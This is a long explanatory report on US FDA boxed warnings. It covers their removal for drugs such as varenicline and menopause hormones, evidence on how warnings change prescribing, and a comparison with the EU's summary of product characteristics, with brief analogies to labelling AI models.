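Varenicline (Chantix), which helps people stop smoking, received a box in July 2009 after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour. Such reports are hard to interpret because quitting smoking can also disturb mood. The FDA required the makers of varenicline and bupropion, which is also used to help people quit, to run a large trial. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in 2016. They had randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo.

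Among people with no psychiatric history, 1.3% of those taking varenicline had a moderate or severe psychiatric reaction, compared with 2.4% of those on placebo. Among people with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA removed the box in December 2016 but kept a warning in the ordinary text of the label. The box had been in place for more than seven years, and it may have led some smokers to avoid an effective way to quit.

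In December 2017, the FDA removed the boxed warning from asthma inhalers that combine a steroid with a long-acting drug that opens the airways. In an earlier trial of about 26,000 patients, 13 people who took one of these long-acting drugs, salmeterol, died of asthma, compared with three on placebo. The FDA had put a box on salmeterol and similar drugs, and also on the combination inhalers. There was good reason to doubt that the combinations had the same risk, because the steroid treats the inflammation that the other drug might leave unchecked.

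In 2011 the FDA required the manufacturers to test the safety of inhalers that combine the long-acting drug with a steroid. Four trials with more than 41,000 patients compared the combinations with steroids alone. The combinations caused no significant increase in hospital stays, intubations or deaths from asthma, and patients who used them had fewer attacks. The agency then removed the box from the combinations, which had received it by analogy with inhalers that contain only the long-acting drug, and left it on the single-drug inhalers.

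Some removals have been quicker. The diabetes drug canagliflozin received a box about amputations in 2017 and lost it in 2020, after new trial data suggested a lower risk. Among the 37 cancer drugs covered in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025), the number of boxed warnings rose after approval for ten and fell for four.

### The menopause hormones

The largest recent removal, of the boxes on hormone products for menopause, has been more controversial. In 2002, a trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, linked one combination of hormones to breast cancer and heart disease. The FDA then added boxes to menopause hormone products, warning of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The boxes also appeared on low-dose vaginal products, from which very little hormone reaches the rest of the body.

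On 10 November 2025 the US health department (HHS) announced that the FDA would begin removing these warnings. It cited a review of the scientific literature, an expert panel in July and public comments. It argued that the women in the trial were 63 on average, more than a decade past the typical age of menopause, and took a formulation that is no longer common. It also said the trial's increase in breast cancer was not statistically significant.

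The point about age is reasonable, but the claim about breast cancer leaves out later evidence. *Association of Menopausal Hormone Therapy With Breast Cancer Incidence and Mortality* (Chlebowski et al., 2020) reports results from about 20 years of follow-up. Women assigned to estrogen with a progestin had 28% more breast cancer than women on placebo, a statistically significant increase. Among women who had had a hysterectomy, those assigned to estrogen alone had 22% less than those on placebo. These results support the complaint that one broad warning misrepresented different products, but they do not support playing down the risk of the combination.

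The HHS also made strong claims about the benefits of hormone therapy. It said randomised studies show lower mortality and fewer fractures among women who start treatment within ten years of menopause. It added that women may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%, but did not attribute these figures to randomised studies. Non-randomised studies could overstate the benefits because women who choose hormones may be healthier to begin with.

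Critics also objected to the procedure. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the FDA convened no advisory committee for the 2025 announcement or its latest changes, and that officials said at a briefing that supporting evidence could follow later. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale warned that broad changes could make the risks less visible to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers. In response to the announcement, the cancer doctors' society ASCO, quoted by Consultant360, stressed that hormone therapy that acts throughout the body remains contraindicated for people who have had breast cancer.

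The removal is still under way. The FDA approved new labels for a first batch of six products on 12 February 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products*). It approved three more, all estradiol patches, on 30 October. EconoTimes put the total at nine and reported that the agency was still reviewing changes proposed by 29 companies. The prescribing information for the three patches still warns of cardiovascular disease and breast cancer, but in a lower tier than the boxed warning.

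Even this large revision will reduce the number of boxed drugs by less than it seems. The HHS said that the FDA was not seeking to remove the endometrial cancer warning from estrogen-only products that act throughout the body, so these will keep a shorter box. Although the FDA has written criteria and can refuse a box, about one drug in three has one. That share seems to have stayed about the same in the samples from 2012 and 2019, so the boxed tier is reserved only in the sense that most drugs are outside it.

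## What boxed warnings change in prescribing and health

Some drugs lose most of their users after an FDA warning, while others are prescribed about as often as before. A 2012 systematic review shows this range. It covers 49 studies, selected from 1,432 records, of how FDA warnings affected prescribing, other care or patients' health. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants, and together they covered 16 drugs or drug classes. Most relied on insurance or pharmacy records, which show what patients received but not why. Because the review includes public advisories and letters to doctors as well as boxed warnings, it cannot isolate the effect of the box.

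The effect of a warning depended partly on what the FDA asked doctors to do. Advice to monitor patients more closely generally reduced use of the drug but increased monitoring only slightly and briefly. Warnings about one specific drug were followed by especially large falls in its use, and the number of patients who switched to a similar drug varied. Repeated warnings had larger but slower effects and reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones. Warnings about one group of patients often changed the treatment of other groups too, which researchers call spillover.

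The monitoring result matters for AI because a label might include instructions for companies to supervise a model more closely. If companies respond as these doctors did, some will stop using the model and few of the rest will add much supervision. This is an inference from medicine that nobody has tested on AI.

Many of the studies behind such reviews are weak. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a safety letter about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that a substantial proportion of evaluations ignore trends that predate the warning, and so may overstate its effect. Better-designed studies tend to report smaller or more mixed effects.

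### Separating a warning from a trend

If doctors are already turning away from a drug, its use will be lower after a warning than before it, even if nobody reads the warning. An interrupted time series deals with this by measuring use at many points before and after the warning. Researchers fit a line to the earlier points, extend it, and check whether later use departs from it. The basic model is:

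use in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *m*

Here *a* is the level of use at the start and *b* is the monthly trend before the warning. *P* is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards, so *c* is the immediate jump or drop. *m* is the number of months since the warning, so *d* is the change in the trend.

In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the 2020 boxed warning on montelukast about serious psychiatric events. They used US commercial insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022 to identify, for each month, patients who had an asthma diagnosis and had used an inhaler in the past year. The October groups ranged from 594,253 patients in 2017 to 747,829 in 2020.

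Before the boxed warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who were not taking montelukast started it each month. The rate dropped by 1.7 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2), or nearly 30%, immediately after the warning and stayed at the lower level.

Existing use changed much more slowly. At the start of the study, 160 of every 1,000 patients had a current supply of montelukast, and use did not drop significantly when the warning came. The trend turned downwards, by 0.9 per 1,000 a month, and by December 2022 an estimated 151.7 per 1,000 had a supply, about 5% below the starting level. Use had been rising slightly before the warning, and compared with a continuation of that rise, use at the end of 2022 was roughly 12% lower. The 5% figure is safer because the earlier rise was too small to distinguish from no trend at all.

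Doctors apparently found it easier not to start patients on montelukast than to take them off it. This could be sensible, since a patient who has taken the drug for years without psychiatric trouble has some evidence that it suits them. Many people with asthma also receive it only after other treatments have failed. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that some patients and doctors may also not have known about the warning.

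Use fell in every age group, but more abruptly in children, who had featured prominently in news coverage. The researchers take this as a sign that the FDA may find it hard to target a warning at particular patients.

The main difficulty is separating the warning's effect from that of the COVID-19 pandemic, because the warning came in March 2020, when many people stopped seeing doctors. The researchers found that use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising while montelukast use fell, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. However, the comparison they describe covers total use, so it is a weaker check on the drop in new prescriptions. The study also left out people without commercial insurance and did not measure whether fewer patients had psychiatric problems or more had asthma attacks.

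Research on fluoroquinolones shows that a comparison group can reverse a study's conclusion. The FDA has put several boxed warnings on these antibiotics, and in July 2016 it restricted their use for sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis and simple urinary infections. An earlier study found that prescribing fell after the 2013 and 2016 warnings. Jia, Flory and colleagues (2026), in *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings*, compared fluoroquinolones with macrolides, a class of antibiotics with overlapping uses and no new warning in the period.

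Prescribing of both classes to older Americans was already falling before 2016, and both declines slowed afterwards. The change in trend differed between the classes by only 2.08 prescriptions per 1,000 patients a year, with a confidence interval from −4.91 to 9.08. Jia and colleagues think the overall decline probably came from hospital and clinic programmes to curb unnecessary antibiotics. Their data do not include why a doctor prescribed a drug, so they could have missed a real fall in its use for sinusitis. Because the series starts in 2013, the year of an earlier boxed warning, it tests only what the 2016 warning added.

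### Anaemia drugs in dialysis and cancer care

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents make the body produce more red blood cells. Doctors give them to people with kidney failure and to cancer patients with anaemia from chemotherapy, mainly to avoid blood transfusions. In March 2007 the FDA added boxed warnings for both uses. It warned that kidney patients had more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood clots when doctors aimed for higher red cell levels. It also warned of earlier death and blood clots in cancer patients.

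Dialysis clinics as a whole hardly responded to the warning. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) compared the 30 months before the warning with the 30 months after it, using Medicare records that covered between 215,000 and 239,000 dialysis patients a month. The average weekly ESA dose was 7% lower after the warning, but the time series showed no significant drop at the warning and no significant trend before or after it.

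This average conceals large differences between patients. Among those with the highest red cell levels, for whom the warning was most relevant, the weekly dose immediately fell by 4,744 units, from an earlier average of about 16,400. Among those with the lowest levels, it rose by 6,220 units. The FDA had told doctors to use enough of the drug to avoid transfusions, so doctors who raised doses may not simply have been disregarding the warning. About two in five monthly readings after the warning were still above the recommended range.

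Non-profit clinics cut the weekly dose by 2,487 units at the time of the warning, while for-profit clinics, which treated about four-fifths of the patients, made no significant change. Medicare paid for each dose separately, and the drugs brought in about 22% of clinics' income. Profit does not fully explain this difference, because one of the two largest for-profit chains cut its doses, and the largest non-profit chain raised its doses from a low starting point.

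In 2011 Medicare began paying clinics a single rate that included the drugs, so each extra dose cost them money. The review *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects* lists several studies that found lower use of the drugs after the change. In one of them, use fell substantially in the United States between 2010 and 2013 but not in the other countries studied. That suggests payment had more influence than the boxed warning, although other things may also have changed in the United States.

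In cancer care, use of the same drugs fell sharply. Thamer and colleagues suggest this was because cancer doctors, unlike dialysis doctors, had to discuss the risks with each patient and complete a signed form. If they are right, boxed warnings work much better when they are paired with a required action.

The dates make this doubtful. Thamer and colleagues place the signed form in 2007, but Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, date the consent programme to 2010. They studied cancer patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. Between 2005 and 2012, the share of patients with chemotherapy anaemia who received epoetin fell from 22% to 1%, and the share who received darbepoetin, a similar drug, fell from 11% to 1%. Use was already declining before the boxed warning, after trials published from 2003 onwards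 linked the drugs to clots and poorer survival. The boxed warning coincided with a further drop in the share of chemotherapy patients receiving each drug, of 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin.

Use of the drugs was already low when the consent programme started, and the study found no further drop. But doctors began to reserve the drugs for patients with more severe anaemia. The average hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) at the start of treatment fell from 30% to 21%. Requiring consent may therefore have improved the choice of patients.

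Soon after the 2007 warning, Medicare also stopped paying for the drugs when a cancer patient's hematocrit was above 30%. Hoque and colleagues cite a study by Bian and others in which Medicare cancer patients' likelihood of receiving the drugs fell by 20.2 percentage points relative to a control group. The study could not separate the effect of the boxed warning from that of the payment rule. VA doctors earn fixed salaries, so their response is better evidence that a warning can have some effect without a financial incentive.

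None of this measurably improved health. Hoque and colleagues found no decrease in blood clots or deaths after either the box or the consent programme, and Bian's study found no decrease in clots. Any benefit may have been too small to detect, because few patients were taking the drugs by then. Still, a regulator could hardly hope for a stronger response than a fall of more than 90% in the use of a risky drug, and even that does not prove that patients came to less harm.

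### The antidepressant warnings

The longest dispute over a boxed warning concerns antidepressants for young people. In October 2003 the FDA announced that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It ordered a boxed warning a year later, required it on labels from January 2005, and extended it to adults up to age 24 in 2007.

The antidepressant warning has a solid basis in randomised trials. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how a panel from Columbia University reclassified reports of suicidal events in 23 trials, without knowing which patients had taken an antidepressant and which a placebo. The odds of such an event were 1.71 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). In a large publicly funded trial, 10 of 109 adolescents on fluoxetine had a suicidal event within 12 weeks,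 compared with 3 of 112 on placebo.

No patient in the 23 trials died by suicide. However, most of the trials excluded people who were already suicidal, and the participants saw clinicians regularly, so ordinary patients might be at greater risk. The trials show that the drugs can increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some young people, but they cannot measure the effects across a country when doctors prescribe less.

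The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients on antidepressants more closely, especially early in treatment. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found only one study of whether doctors did so. In that study, fewer than 5% of young patients had as many contacts with a clinician as the FDA recommended, the same share as before the warnings, according to HCPLive's *Youth Reluctant to Seek Mental Health Care Post-Black-Box Warning on Antidepressants*. One study is weak evidence, but it agrees with the wider finding that warnings do little to increase monitoring.

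Treatment, by contrast, changed considerably. Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs could best rule out bias. HMP Global Learning Network's *Increase in Suicidality Associated With FDA Black Box Warning Implementation* reports that doctor visits for depression and new diagnoses fell by 20% to 45%, and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide rose. The reviewers concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good and asked the FDA to consider replacing the box with a routine warning or removing it.

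The reviewers base their case on timing and consistency. Several outcomes worsened soon after the warnings, in different data sets, and no study in the review found that care improved or suicides fell. They considered social media, the opioid epidemic and the 2008 recession as other explanations but rejected them because the timing or the age groups did not fit.

#### The defence of the box

Spielmans and colleagues wrote before that review appeared, but many of their objections apply to the kinds of evidence it uses. One concerns how suicide attempts are measured. Insurance records seldom identify them reliably, so researchers often count poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead. In a US validation study, about a third of these poisonings were not suicide attempts, and the measure detected only 40% of actual attempts. This makes the size of any increase very uncertain, but it casts less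 doubt on the direction of the change, since a measure that misses the same share of attempts every year can still show a rise.

They also question the timing. An influential 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% increase in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, but the FDA did not order the box until October 2004. This objection is not decisive, because the October 2003 advisory could have had an earlier effect. A stronger objection is that Gibbons and colleagues predicted a further increase in 2005, which did not happen.

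Britain's regulator also warned about these drugs in 2003, and prescribing fell further there. Antidepressant prescriptions for young people dropped by between 40% and 50% in two years, yet youth suicide in England and Wales continued its earlier decline, and the trend in hospital admissions for self-harm did not change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that less treatment quickly leads to a large rise in suicides. However, countries differ in many ways, and youth suicides are rare enough for a small rise to go unnoticed.

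Spielmans and colleagues cite a national survey in which the share of children and adolescents taking antidepressants fell from about 2.25% to 1.75% after the warning and had recovered by 2009. The share did not fall among those whose parents rated them as severely impaired, which suggests that doctors became more cautious with milder cases but continued to treat the most serious ones.

The two sides can describe the same figures very differently. A fall from 2.25% to 1.75% is half a percentage point, which Spielmans and colleagues would consider small, but it also means that more than a fifth of the young people on antidepressants were no longer taking them.

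Researchers also disagree about whether psychotherapy rose or fell after the warning. Spielmans and colleagues point to a study of 40,309 young people with newly diagnosed depression. Antidepressant treatment in the first six months fell from 42% to 35% after the warning, while psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%. Soumerai and colleagues report that psychotherapy visits fell. Both findings could be true, because the first study includes only young people who received a diagnosis, and diagnoses were falling.

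There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, at least for several years. The evidence that they increased suicides is much weaker because it depends on national trends, which have many possible causes. Spielmans and colleagues show how easily such trends can mislead. In later US data, antidepressant use and suicide attempts rose together, which, taken at face value, would suggest the opposite conclusion. The trial evidence, however strong, does not settle whether the box was a good idea, because an accurate warning can still do harm if it keeps people from treatment they need.

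A boxed warning can also affect the treatment of patients it doesn't cover. The FDA's first antidepressant warnings were about children, but treatment of adult depression in primary care also changed after them. A doctor may remember that antidepressants have a suicide warning but forget which ages it covers, and a worried patient may never have known.

The argument over the antidepressant warning continues. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that studies of individual patients point to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicide among young people. They also report that, more than 20 years after the warning was introduced, the US health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, wrongly told Congress that it warns of homicidal behaviour.

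British officials have moved in the opposite direction from the one Soumerai and colleagues recommend. In October 2026 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced measures to improve how patients learn about the risk of suicidal thoughts (*Antidepressants*, 2026). These include a patient card, which pharmacies may stock before it is more widely available in medicine packs (Marshall, *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*, 2026).

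### When a warning takes effect

A clear instruction seems to help. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) examines two British warnings, neither of them boxed, that antipsychotic drugs increase the risk of stroke and death in older people with dementia. In March 2004 the MHRA sent all prescribers an urgent letter telling them not to use two named drugs for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, and to review patients already taking drugs of this type. In March 2009 it warned about all antipsychotics, but in a bulletin that had a limited circulation and mostly gave general advice to weigh the risks carefully.

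In 87 Scottish general practices, the share of dementia patients on an antipsychotic had been rising steadily, but it fell by 5.9 percentage points immediately after the letter and then stopped rising. The bulletin had no immediate effect. Prescribing declined gradually over the next two years, from 18.4% to 13.5%, mainly because doctors started fewer patients on the drugs, but other official guidance published around the same time may have contributed. The letter differed from the bulletin in both its instructions and its delivery, so the study cannot show which difference mattered more.

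Doctors can also follow a warning more easily if they have something else to prescribe. When the FDA warned about psychiatric reactions to varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, patients could switch to nicotine patches or gum. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) found in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* that the number of VA patients taking varenicline fell by 68.7% in the year after a public advisory in February 2008, while the number using nicotine replacement rose by 32.1%.

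Most of that drop happened before varenicline had a boxed warning. The FDA added one in July 2009, and use fell by a further 18.5% over the following year. By then many of the doctors and patients who would respond to a warning had already done so. A study that began in 2009 would have found a modest effect because it would have missed most of the decline.

Publicity and enforcement probably explain why the VA reacted so strongly. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, varenicline prescriptions fell by 38.0% after the advisory. The VA had also faced critical newspaper reports and a congressional hearing whose title called varenicline a "suicide-inducing drug". It issued its own warnings and required staff to assess patients' suicide risk before prescribing the drug. These measures came too close together for Desai and colleagues to separate their effects.

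Publicity and enforcement can amplify the response to a mistaken warning as readily as to a correct one, as the case of varenicline shows. The FDA removed the drug's boxed warning in 2016, after the trial it had ordered failed to confirm the risk. Desai and colleagues estimate that, if VA use had stayed at its 2008 level, another 411,712 patients would have taken varenicline and 20,544 more would have quit smoking. They estimate that the lower use may have led to 454 deaths. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are speculative, because they combine quit rates and death rates from other groups of patients.

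Insurers could enforce a box by refusing to pay for the drug or by requiring approval first. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2017) examined whether Medicare drug plans did so. It covered ten new boxes, issued between 2007 and 2013, that warned of death or heart and circulation problems. All ten were on drugs with at least one alternative that had no box, so a restriction should have been relatively easy to justify.

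Two years later, coverage had become stricter on average for five of the ten, looser for one and no different for four. The response could vary widely even for a single drug. The 2007 box about heart failure on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had no significant effect on coverage, but after a stronger box about heart attacks in 2011, the share of plans that covered it without restrictions fell from 57% to 32% within a year. Yet coverage of the thyroid drug propylthiouracil, which every plan had paid for without restrictions, did not change significantly after the FDA warned in 2010 that it could cause fatal liver failure and reserved it for patients who could not tolerate the usual alternative.

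Dhruva and colleagues also list reasons why doctors may keep prescribing a boxed drug. They may not know about the warning, may think it does not apply to their patient, or may judge that the drug is still the best choice and manage the risk in other ways. Insurance claims look the same in all these cases.

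## How the European Union warns through detailed product documents

In the European Union (EU), the approved reference text on a medicine for health professionals is the summary of product characteristics (SmPC). It usually has no box at the top and describes serious risks in numbered sections, alongside doses and interactions. Europe is therefore the closest thing to a comparison group for the boxed warning, though an imperfect one, because some European documents contain boxes and US labels are also long.

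### What the SmPC contains

A company applying to sell a medicine in the EU must submit a draft summary of product characteristics (SmPC). The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) calls the approved text "an intrinsic and integral part of the marketing authorisation", and the company may not change it without the regulator's approval.

Every SmPC has the same sections in the same order. The name, composition and form of the medicine come first. Section 4 then covers the approved uses (4.1), dose (4.2), contraindications (4.3), warnings and precautions (4.4), interactions (4.5), fertility and pregnancy (4.6), driving (4.7), undesirable effects (4.8) and overdose (4.9). The remaining sections deal mainly with pharmacology, ingredients and storage. The SmPC has no equivalent of Highlights, the half-page summary on newer US labels, so a doctor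 in a hurry has to know which section to check.

Section 4.3 lists the situations in which doctors must not give the medicine. A lack of data is not enough to put a group of patients on that list. For example, if the trials left out people with kidney failure, those patients normally belong in section 4.4, unless there is a reason to predict harm, such as when the kidneys remove the drug from the body.

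A risk belongs in section 4.4 only if it calls for a precaution or if health professionals need a warning about it. Warnings should appear in order of importance. If patients need monitoring, the text should explain why, when and how. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many medicines for the whole EU and trains people to write these documents. Its slide set *Section 4.4* excludes detailed descriptions of reactions that come with no recommendation. This helps prevent over-warning because the writer has to think about what the reader should do. But it doesn't limit the number of warnings, and writers can easily add a recommendation such as "monitor the patient".

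Section 4.8 is the full list. It includes every reaction for which a causal link to the medicine is at least a reasonable possibility, arranged by the part of the body affected and then by frequency:

| Term | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
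| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The table in section 4.8 of the SmPC groups reactions by frequency and orders them by seriousness only within each group, so a rare, fatal reaction can appear below a common, trivial one. Section 4.4 ranks risks by importance. The SmPC therefore separates importance from likelihood, which the signal words DANGER and WARNING combine. A doctor may need to read both sections to learn how bad a reaction is and how often it happens.

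These frequencies are the rates among people who took the medicine, without subtracting the rate on placebo. In the montelukast trials, headaches were almost as common on placebo as on the drug. A European table based on those trials would still list headache as "very common" if the assessors accepted that the drug causes it. Companies may add the placebo rate for comparison, but they don't have to.

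Some reactions come to light only after approval. If suitable studies included *X* people and none of them had the reaction, the Commission takes 3/*X* as the upper limit for its true rate. The 3 comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − *p*)^*X* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*X* when *X* is large

With 3,600 people, the limit is 1 in 1,200 and the reaction counts as "rare". The true rate could be far lower. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI model that passed all 3,600 tests, but only if the tests resembled real use, which is hard to ensure when some users look for failures on purpose.

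### The leaflet for patients

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every pack to contain a leaflet for patients unless the packaging itself carries all the required information. The company has to write the leaflet in accordance with the summary of product characteristics (SmPC), so both should cover the same risks. In the United States, the FDA requires a Medication Guide only for certain drugs, such as montelukast.

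The European Parliament and Council also require the leaflet to be clear and understandable, and require companies to consult patients on it. Under the Commission's readability guideline, a leaflet passes if 90% of the adults who test it can find a given piece of information and 90% of those show that they understand it, so at least 81% of all testers must do both.

The leaflet test is a stricter check than the FDA applied to its own label format in 2006, when it declined to test whether the format would improve prescribing. But participants are answering questions, so they already know what to look for. The test can't show whether patients at home would open the leaflet, or whether they would notice the most serious risk without prompting, which is the problem a box is meant to solve.

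### Europe's own boxes

The European Commission allows especially important safety information to appear in bold type inside a box "in exceptional cases", although people often claim that Europe has no boxed warnings. The box goes with the other warnings in section 4.4, so a doctor reaches it only after the approved uses, doses and contraindications.

EMA's slides include an example box for a medicine given by infusion. The box warns of severe drowsiness, convulsions, numbness and paralysis, from which some patients did not fully recover after stopping the drug, and instructs doctors to stop treatment at the first sign of moderate or worse symptoms. The slide does not name the drug, but the details fit nelarabine, a leukaemia medicine whose US label has a box about the same reactions. The two systems put the box for this risk in different places but give doctors nearly the same warning.

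The Commission does not define what counts as an exceptional case, whereas the FDA has published criteria for its boxes. A vague rule may keep boxes rarer, because a company or official cannot point to a criterion that a risk meets. The vagueness also makes it harder to explain why one drug has a box and another doesn't.

Much of what the FDA puts in boxes appears in the ordinary sections of a summary of product characteristics (SmPC). A restriction to hospital use, for instance, belongs in section 4.2, with the dose. A reaction that blood tests can catch early belongs in section 4.4, with the other warnings. This puts each instruction where a doctor is likely to need it, but a doctor who has prescribed the drug for years may have no reason to reread those sections.

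### The black triangle

Some SmPCs do have a conspicuous mark at the top, an upside-down black triangle, which is easy to mistake for a danger sign. Since 2013 it has marked medicines under additional monitoring, which regulators watch especially closely because they have less evidence about them. Most of these medicines contain a new active substance or have makers that must still provide further safety studies to the regulator. Beside the triangle is a request for health professionals to report any suspected reactions. The triangle also appears in the leaflet and normally stays for five years.

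The triangle therefore indicates uncertainty, whatever the severity of the known risks. A new eye drop with only mild known side effects can have one, while warfarin, whose dangers doctors have understood for decades, does not. A similar mark would probably appear on every frontier AI model, since developers replace their models long before anyone has used them for five years.

### The same risk in both systems

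The opioid painkiller fentanyl can slow a patient's breathing until it stops. EMA uses this risk as an example of how an SmPC should address one danger across its sections. US labels for fentanyl products that patients use at home cover the same topics in much the same order, but add a boxed warning at the front.

| Information about slowed breathing | European SmPC | US label |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent warning at the start | None | Boxed warning |
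| Adjust the dose to each patient | 4.2 | Section 2 |
| Do not give to patients with severe breathing problems | 4.3 | Section 4 |
| Watch patients for slowed breathing | 4.4 | Section 5 |
| Alcohol, sedatives and similar drugs add to the effect | 4.5 | Section 7, also in the box |
| Listed among the adverse reactions | 4.8 | Section 6 |

A European doctor who reads the whole document learns about as much as an American doctor. The boxed warning helps doctors who read only the first page, or who read everything but forget which of the many risks is most likely to kill.

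The difference is larger for the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac). US and European regulators have both approved it for depression in children aged eight and over. The US label has the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour that all antidepressants share. The European document describes this risk in ordinary text in section 4.4 and lists it again in section 4.8. But section 4.1 limits the drug's use in patients under 18 to moderate or severe depression that has not improved after four to six sessions of psychological therapy.

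That limit changes what the drug is approved for, which a box around a warning does not. In the US, fluoxetine is still approved for a child with mild depression, but a European doctor who gives it to the same child is prescribing outside the approval. European doctors are generally free to do so, but they have to justify it. The FDA can also narrow a drug's approved use, as it did with montelukast for hay fever. Looking only for boxed warnings would miss some of the strongest steps that regulators take.

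### How much the two documents list

*Variation in adverse drug reactions listed in product information* (Cornelius, Liu and colleagues, 2016) found that European documents listed fewer harms on average than US ones, the opposite of what we would expect if Europe relied on detail and the United States on a short warning. The study covered eight anticonvulsants and four antidepressants that the same company sold in both places, and counted every harm in the sections on warnings and adverse reactions. The median was 114 in the SmPC and 201 in the US document.

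US labels listed more harms on average, but the gap varied widely between drugs. Gabapentin, an anticonvulsant, had 425 listed harms in the United States and 117 in Europe, and the antidepressant clomipramine had 325 and 96. For five of the twelve drugs, the European list was longer. Fluoxetine, for example, had 111 harms in its SmPC and 95 on its US label.

The lists also had little in common. On average, 29% of the terms that appeared in either document appeared in both, ranging from 14% for clomipramine and lamotrigine to 60% for the antidepressant duloxetine. Some of the differences are only in wording, because the companies used different medical dictionaries and one document may have "somnolence" where the other has "drowsiness". Different cut-offs for listing a reaction also contribute. Some US documents included every reaction that affected at least 2% of patients and was more common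 than on placebo, while others required 5% and twice the placebo rate, and several used more than one rule.

Differences in wording probably don't account for everything. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* compared Danish and US documents for 40 drugs, which together listed 4,003 reactions. The two countries' documents differed on 53% of them. Most of these discrepancies were reactions listed only in the US documents (39% of the total), while 8% of the total appeared only in the Danish ones. The reactions missing from one country's documents ranged from flushing to pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung.

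In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Adverse drug reaction profiles vary between Europe and United States*, Victoria Cornelius suggested that US companies may be overcautious because they fear lawsuits. The Supreme Court noted a similar incentive in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Stephen Evans, a drug safety researcher not involved in the study, thought that the US label also had a lower threshold for including events that the drug might not have caused. Neither explanation accounts for the five drugs whose European lists were longer.

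Information that helped readers tell grave reactions from trivial ones might make the long lists tolerable, but Cornelius and colleagues found almost none. Only four US documents gave any information on severity, and only for a few reactions. One US document gave information on how long a reaction lasts, and no document in either system covered whether reactions are reversible. Nine of the twelve US documents gave a risk figure for most reactions seen in trials, compared with five of the twelve European ones.

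A doctor facing 200 harms with so little context needs some way to sort them. The US label has the box for this, and the SmPC has the order of warnings in section 4.4. Both documents are long, but the US label usually has a prominent warning at the front. Similarly, adding a boxed warning to the front of a 200-page system card for a frontier AI model would not shorten the card or correct any faults in its contents.

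### Whether readers find what matters

There is more evidence about patients than about doctors. In 2017 the Commission reported to the European Parliament that both documents had shortcomings, with more in the leaflet. The leaflet's language was often too complex and its layout unhelpful, especially for older people and those who read poorly. The law already required leaflets to be clear, so the legal duty was evidently not enough.

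The frequency terms are a particular weakness. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave patients taking statins information about side effects, using either words such as "common" and "rare" or percentages. The patients who read the words thought the side effects were much more likely. In everyday speech, "common" suggests something that happens to many people, but a leaflet may use it for a reaction that affects one patient in fifty. An AI warning that used "low", "high" and "critical" without numbers could be misread in the same way.

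Companies don't have to test the SmPC on doctors, although they must test the leaflet on patients. Cornelius told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the volume of listed reactions was often overwhelming and that it was hard to see how prescribers could use it. She based this judgement on reading the documents, and her study did not observe any doctors. Her view is consistent with the FDA's surveys, in which doctors preferred short summaries.

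The EU has considered something closer to the American design. In 2008 the Commission proposed adding a summary of essential information to both documents, with a black border around it in the leaflet. The 2010 law left this out and asked instead for the report on shortcomings. That report, published in 2017, presented a key information section as an idea to explore, so the EU's lack of a prominent summary is not based on proof that readers manage well without one.

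### Which system protects patients better

The two comparisons of US and European documents counted listed reactions and did not measure patients' health, so they don't show whether either system prevents more injuries or deaths. Comparing injury rates would not settle the question either, because countries also differ in which drugs they approve, what insurers pay for and how easily patients can see a doctor.

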